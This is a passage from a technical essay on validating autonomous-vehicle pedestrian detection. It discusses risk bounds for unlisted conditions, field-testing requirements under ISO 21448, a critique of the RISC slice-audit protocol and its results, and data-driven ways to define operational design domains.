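The table assumes that the listed slices cover everything the car will meet. A more honest sum has an extra term:

R ≤ Σ e_i · u_i + e_U · f_U

Here e_i and u_i are the exposure and upper bound for each named slice, and e_U and f_U are the exposure to unnamed conditions and the failure rate in them. If unnamed conditions make up 1% of encounters and the car always fails in them, they add 0.01, nearly three times the total for the named slices.

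Slice discovery on a fixed dataset cannot bound this term. If the dataset contains no people on electric scooters, two detectors can give identical results on every image even though one recognises scooter riders on the road and the other never does. Any discovery method that uses only the dataset and the results will return the same slices for both.

A larger dataset reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose 1,000 unusual conditions each occur in one of every 10,000 encounters. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would miss about 370 of these conditions, which together make up 3.7% of encounters. Real datasets can have larger gaps because they come from particular routes and seasons and traffic changes after collection.

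Simulation can uncover some missing conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes generating layouts and flagging those in which a navigation system breaks its safety limits. In ISO 21448 terms, a flagged scenario moves from "unknown and hazardous" to "known and hazardous", and engineers then try to make it safe. They cannot tell from the number of scenarios found how many remain unknown.

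Field tests give more direct evidence because the car meets both named and unnamed conditions at their natural rates. Betschinske and colleagues discuss an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency braking system must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers cause one such collision every million kilometres, the test car must cover about 3 million km without unnecessary braking, according to the 3/n rule. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for shortening this distance and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace field testing.

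Field test results also depend on the mix of conditions. The usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate per kilometre, but a weak slice makes the rate vary with conditions. If a fleet drives mostly in summer, its measured failure rate may be a poor estimate of the rate on dark winter evenings.

### RISC and the value of reporting coverage

In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) proposes a protocol for choosing which images to audit. A language model suggests slices, and engineers give a weight to each one they adopt. A program then tags the images, adds up the weights of each image's slices, and selects the images with the highest totals. The final report states how well the audit covers each slice.

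Hüger tried Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC) on 1,000 street images with a small YOLOv8 detector. The table compares 200 images chosen with RISC to 200 chosen at random.

| Result | Random | RISC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images counted as critical failures | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Share of pedestrians missed | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Night images | 0 | 2 |
| Glare images | 1 | 0 |

The rise from 34.0% with random auditing to 98.5% with RISC mostly reflects how Hüger counted failures. An image counted as a failure only if the detector missed a pedestrian in it and the image belonged to at least one risk slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 belonged to no risk slice, so only the other 366 were eligible. A random audit of 200 images would include about 73 eligible ones, and 68 counted as failures, or about 93% of the eligible images. RISC selected only eligible images, and 197 of its 200 counted as failures.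 Among eligible images, the failure rate therefore rose only from about 93% to 98.5%.

The detector missed most pedestrians in both audits, so almost any image with several people would contain a failure. The tags are also weak because the slices for small pedestrians, crowds and people near vehicles depend on the detector's own output. If the detector finds nobody in a crowded street, the image cannot enter any of these slices, and RISC may give the detector's worst failure a score of zero. Hüger acknowledges that the tags and the tested detector can fail together, and describes the results as a measure of what the audit found rather than of the detector's robustness.

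Coverage reporting is the more useful part of the protocol. Only two of the 1,000 images were tagged as night, and RISC selected both. Even if the detector had found every pedestrian in them, the upper bound on its failure rate at night would be 78%, treating the images as two independent trials. At the same frequency, a team would need about 150,000 images to get 300 night images. Reporting the count of two shows readers that the audit cannot support a claim about night driving.

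RISC also selected none of the three glare images, because glare had a lower weight than more common slices. Hüger had set that weight lower partly because glare was rare in the dataset, so a gap in the data led to less testing of that condition. Hüger suggests reserving part of the audit for each slice, which would help, but three images would still be too few.

### Fixed dimensions or open-ended discovery

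If a search follows the dimensions of the ODD, as Gannamaneni and colleagues prefer, engineers can trace each result to a requirement, a dataset and a test. The researchers add that the name an analyst gives a cluster is also a kind of label, but analysts usually assume it fits the cluster's members.

The drawback is that the experts may have left something out of the ODD. ISO 21448 treats an incomplete specification as a possible functional insufficiency, and gives the example of a system that cannot handle unusual road signs because the specification omitted them. A cluster of errors might reveal such a gap.

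A search along fixed dimensions supports the terms for named slices in the risk sum. Open-ended discovery can suggest a new condition, which the team then has to define, label and test like the others. If open-ended discovery finds nothing new, the team still has no bound on the term for unnamed slices.

A third approach derives the operating conditions themselves from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can often state the range of each parameter but struggle to describe how parameters such as weather, visibility and landing speed depend on one another. Their method treats every recorded operating condition as a point and gives it an affinity function α_i, which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. It combines them as follows:

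α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x))

If a new condition has an affinity of 0.6 to one recorded point, 0.5 to another, and almost none to the rest, its total affinity is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the operational design domain (ODD) if this total reaches a threshold set using held-out data. If a point known to lie outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the affinity functions around nearby points. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case.

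This can capture combinations that a list of separate ranges would miss, but it does not show where the system works well. A condition recorded once extends the ODD as much as one recorded thousands of times, although the method keeps the counts as separate evidence of coverage. The method also uses only recorded parameters, so if the data include light and speed but not occlusion, a partly hidden pedestrian at night can fall inside the ODD without anyone having considered the case.

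Boundaries learned from test results also need review. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to refine an ODD from simulated runs. For one combination of high speed and heavy rain, the resulting rules included visibility of up to about 2.6 km in the ODD but excluded better visibility. An engineer would expect the reverse, so the boundary may reflect a chance pattern in the simulated runs.
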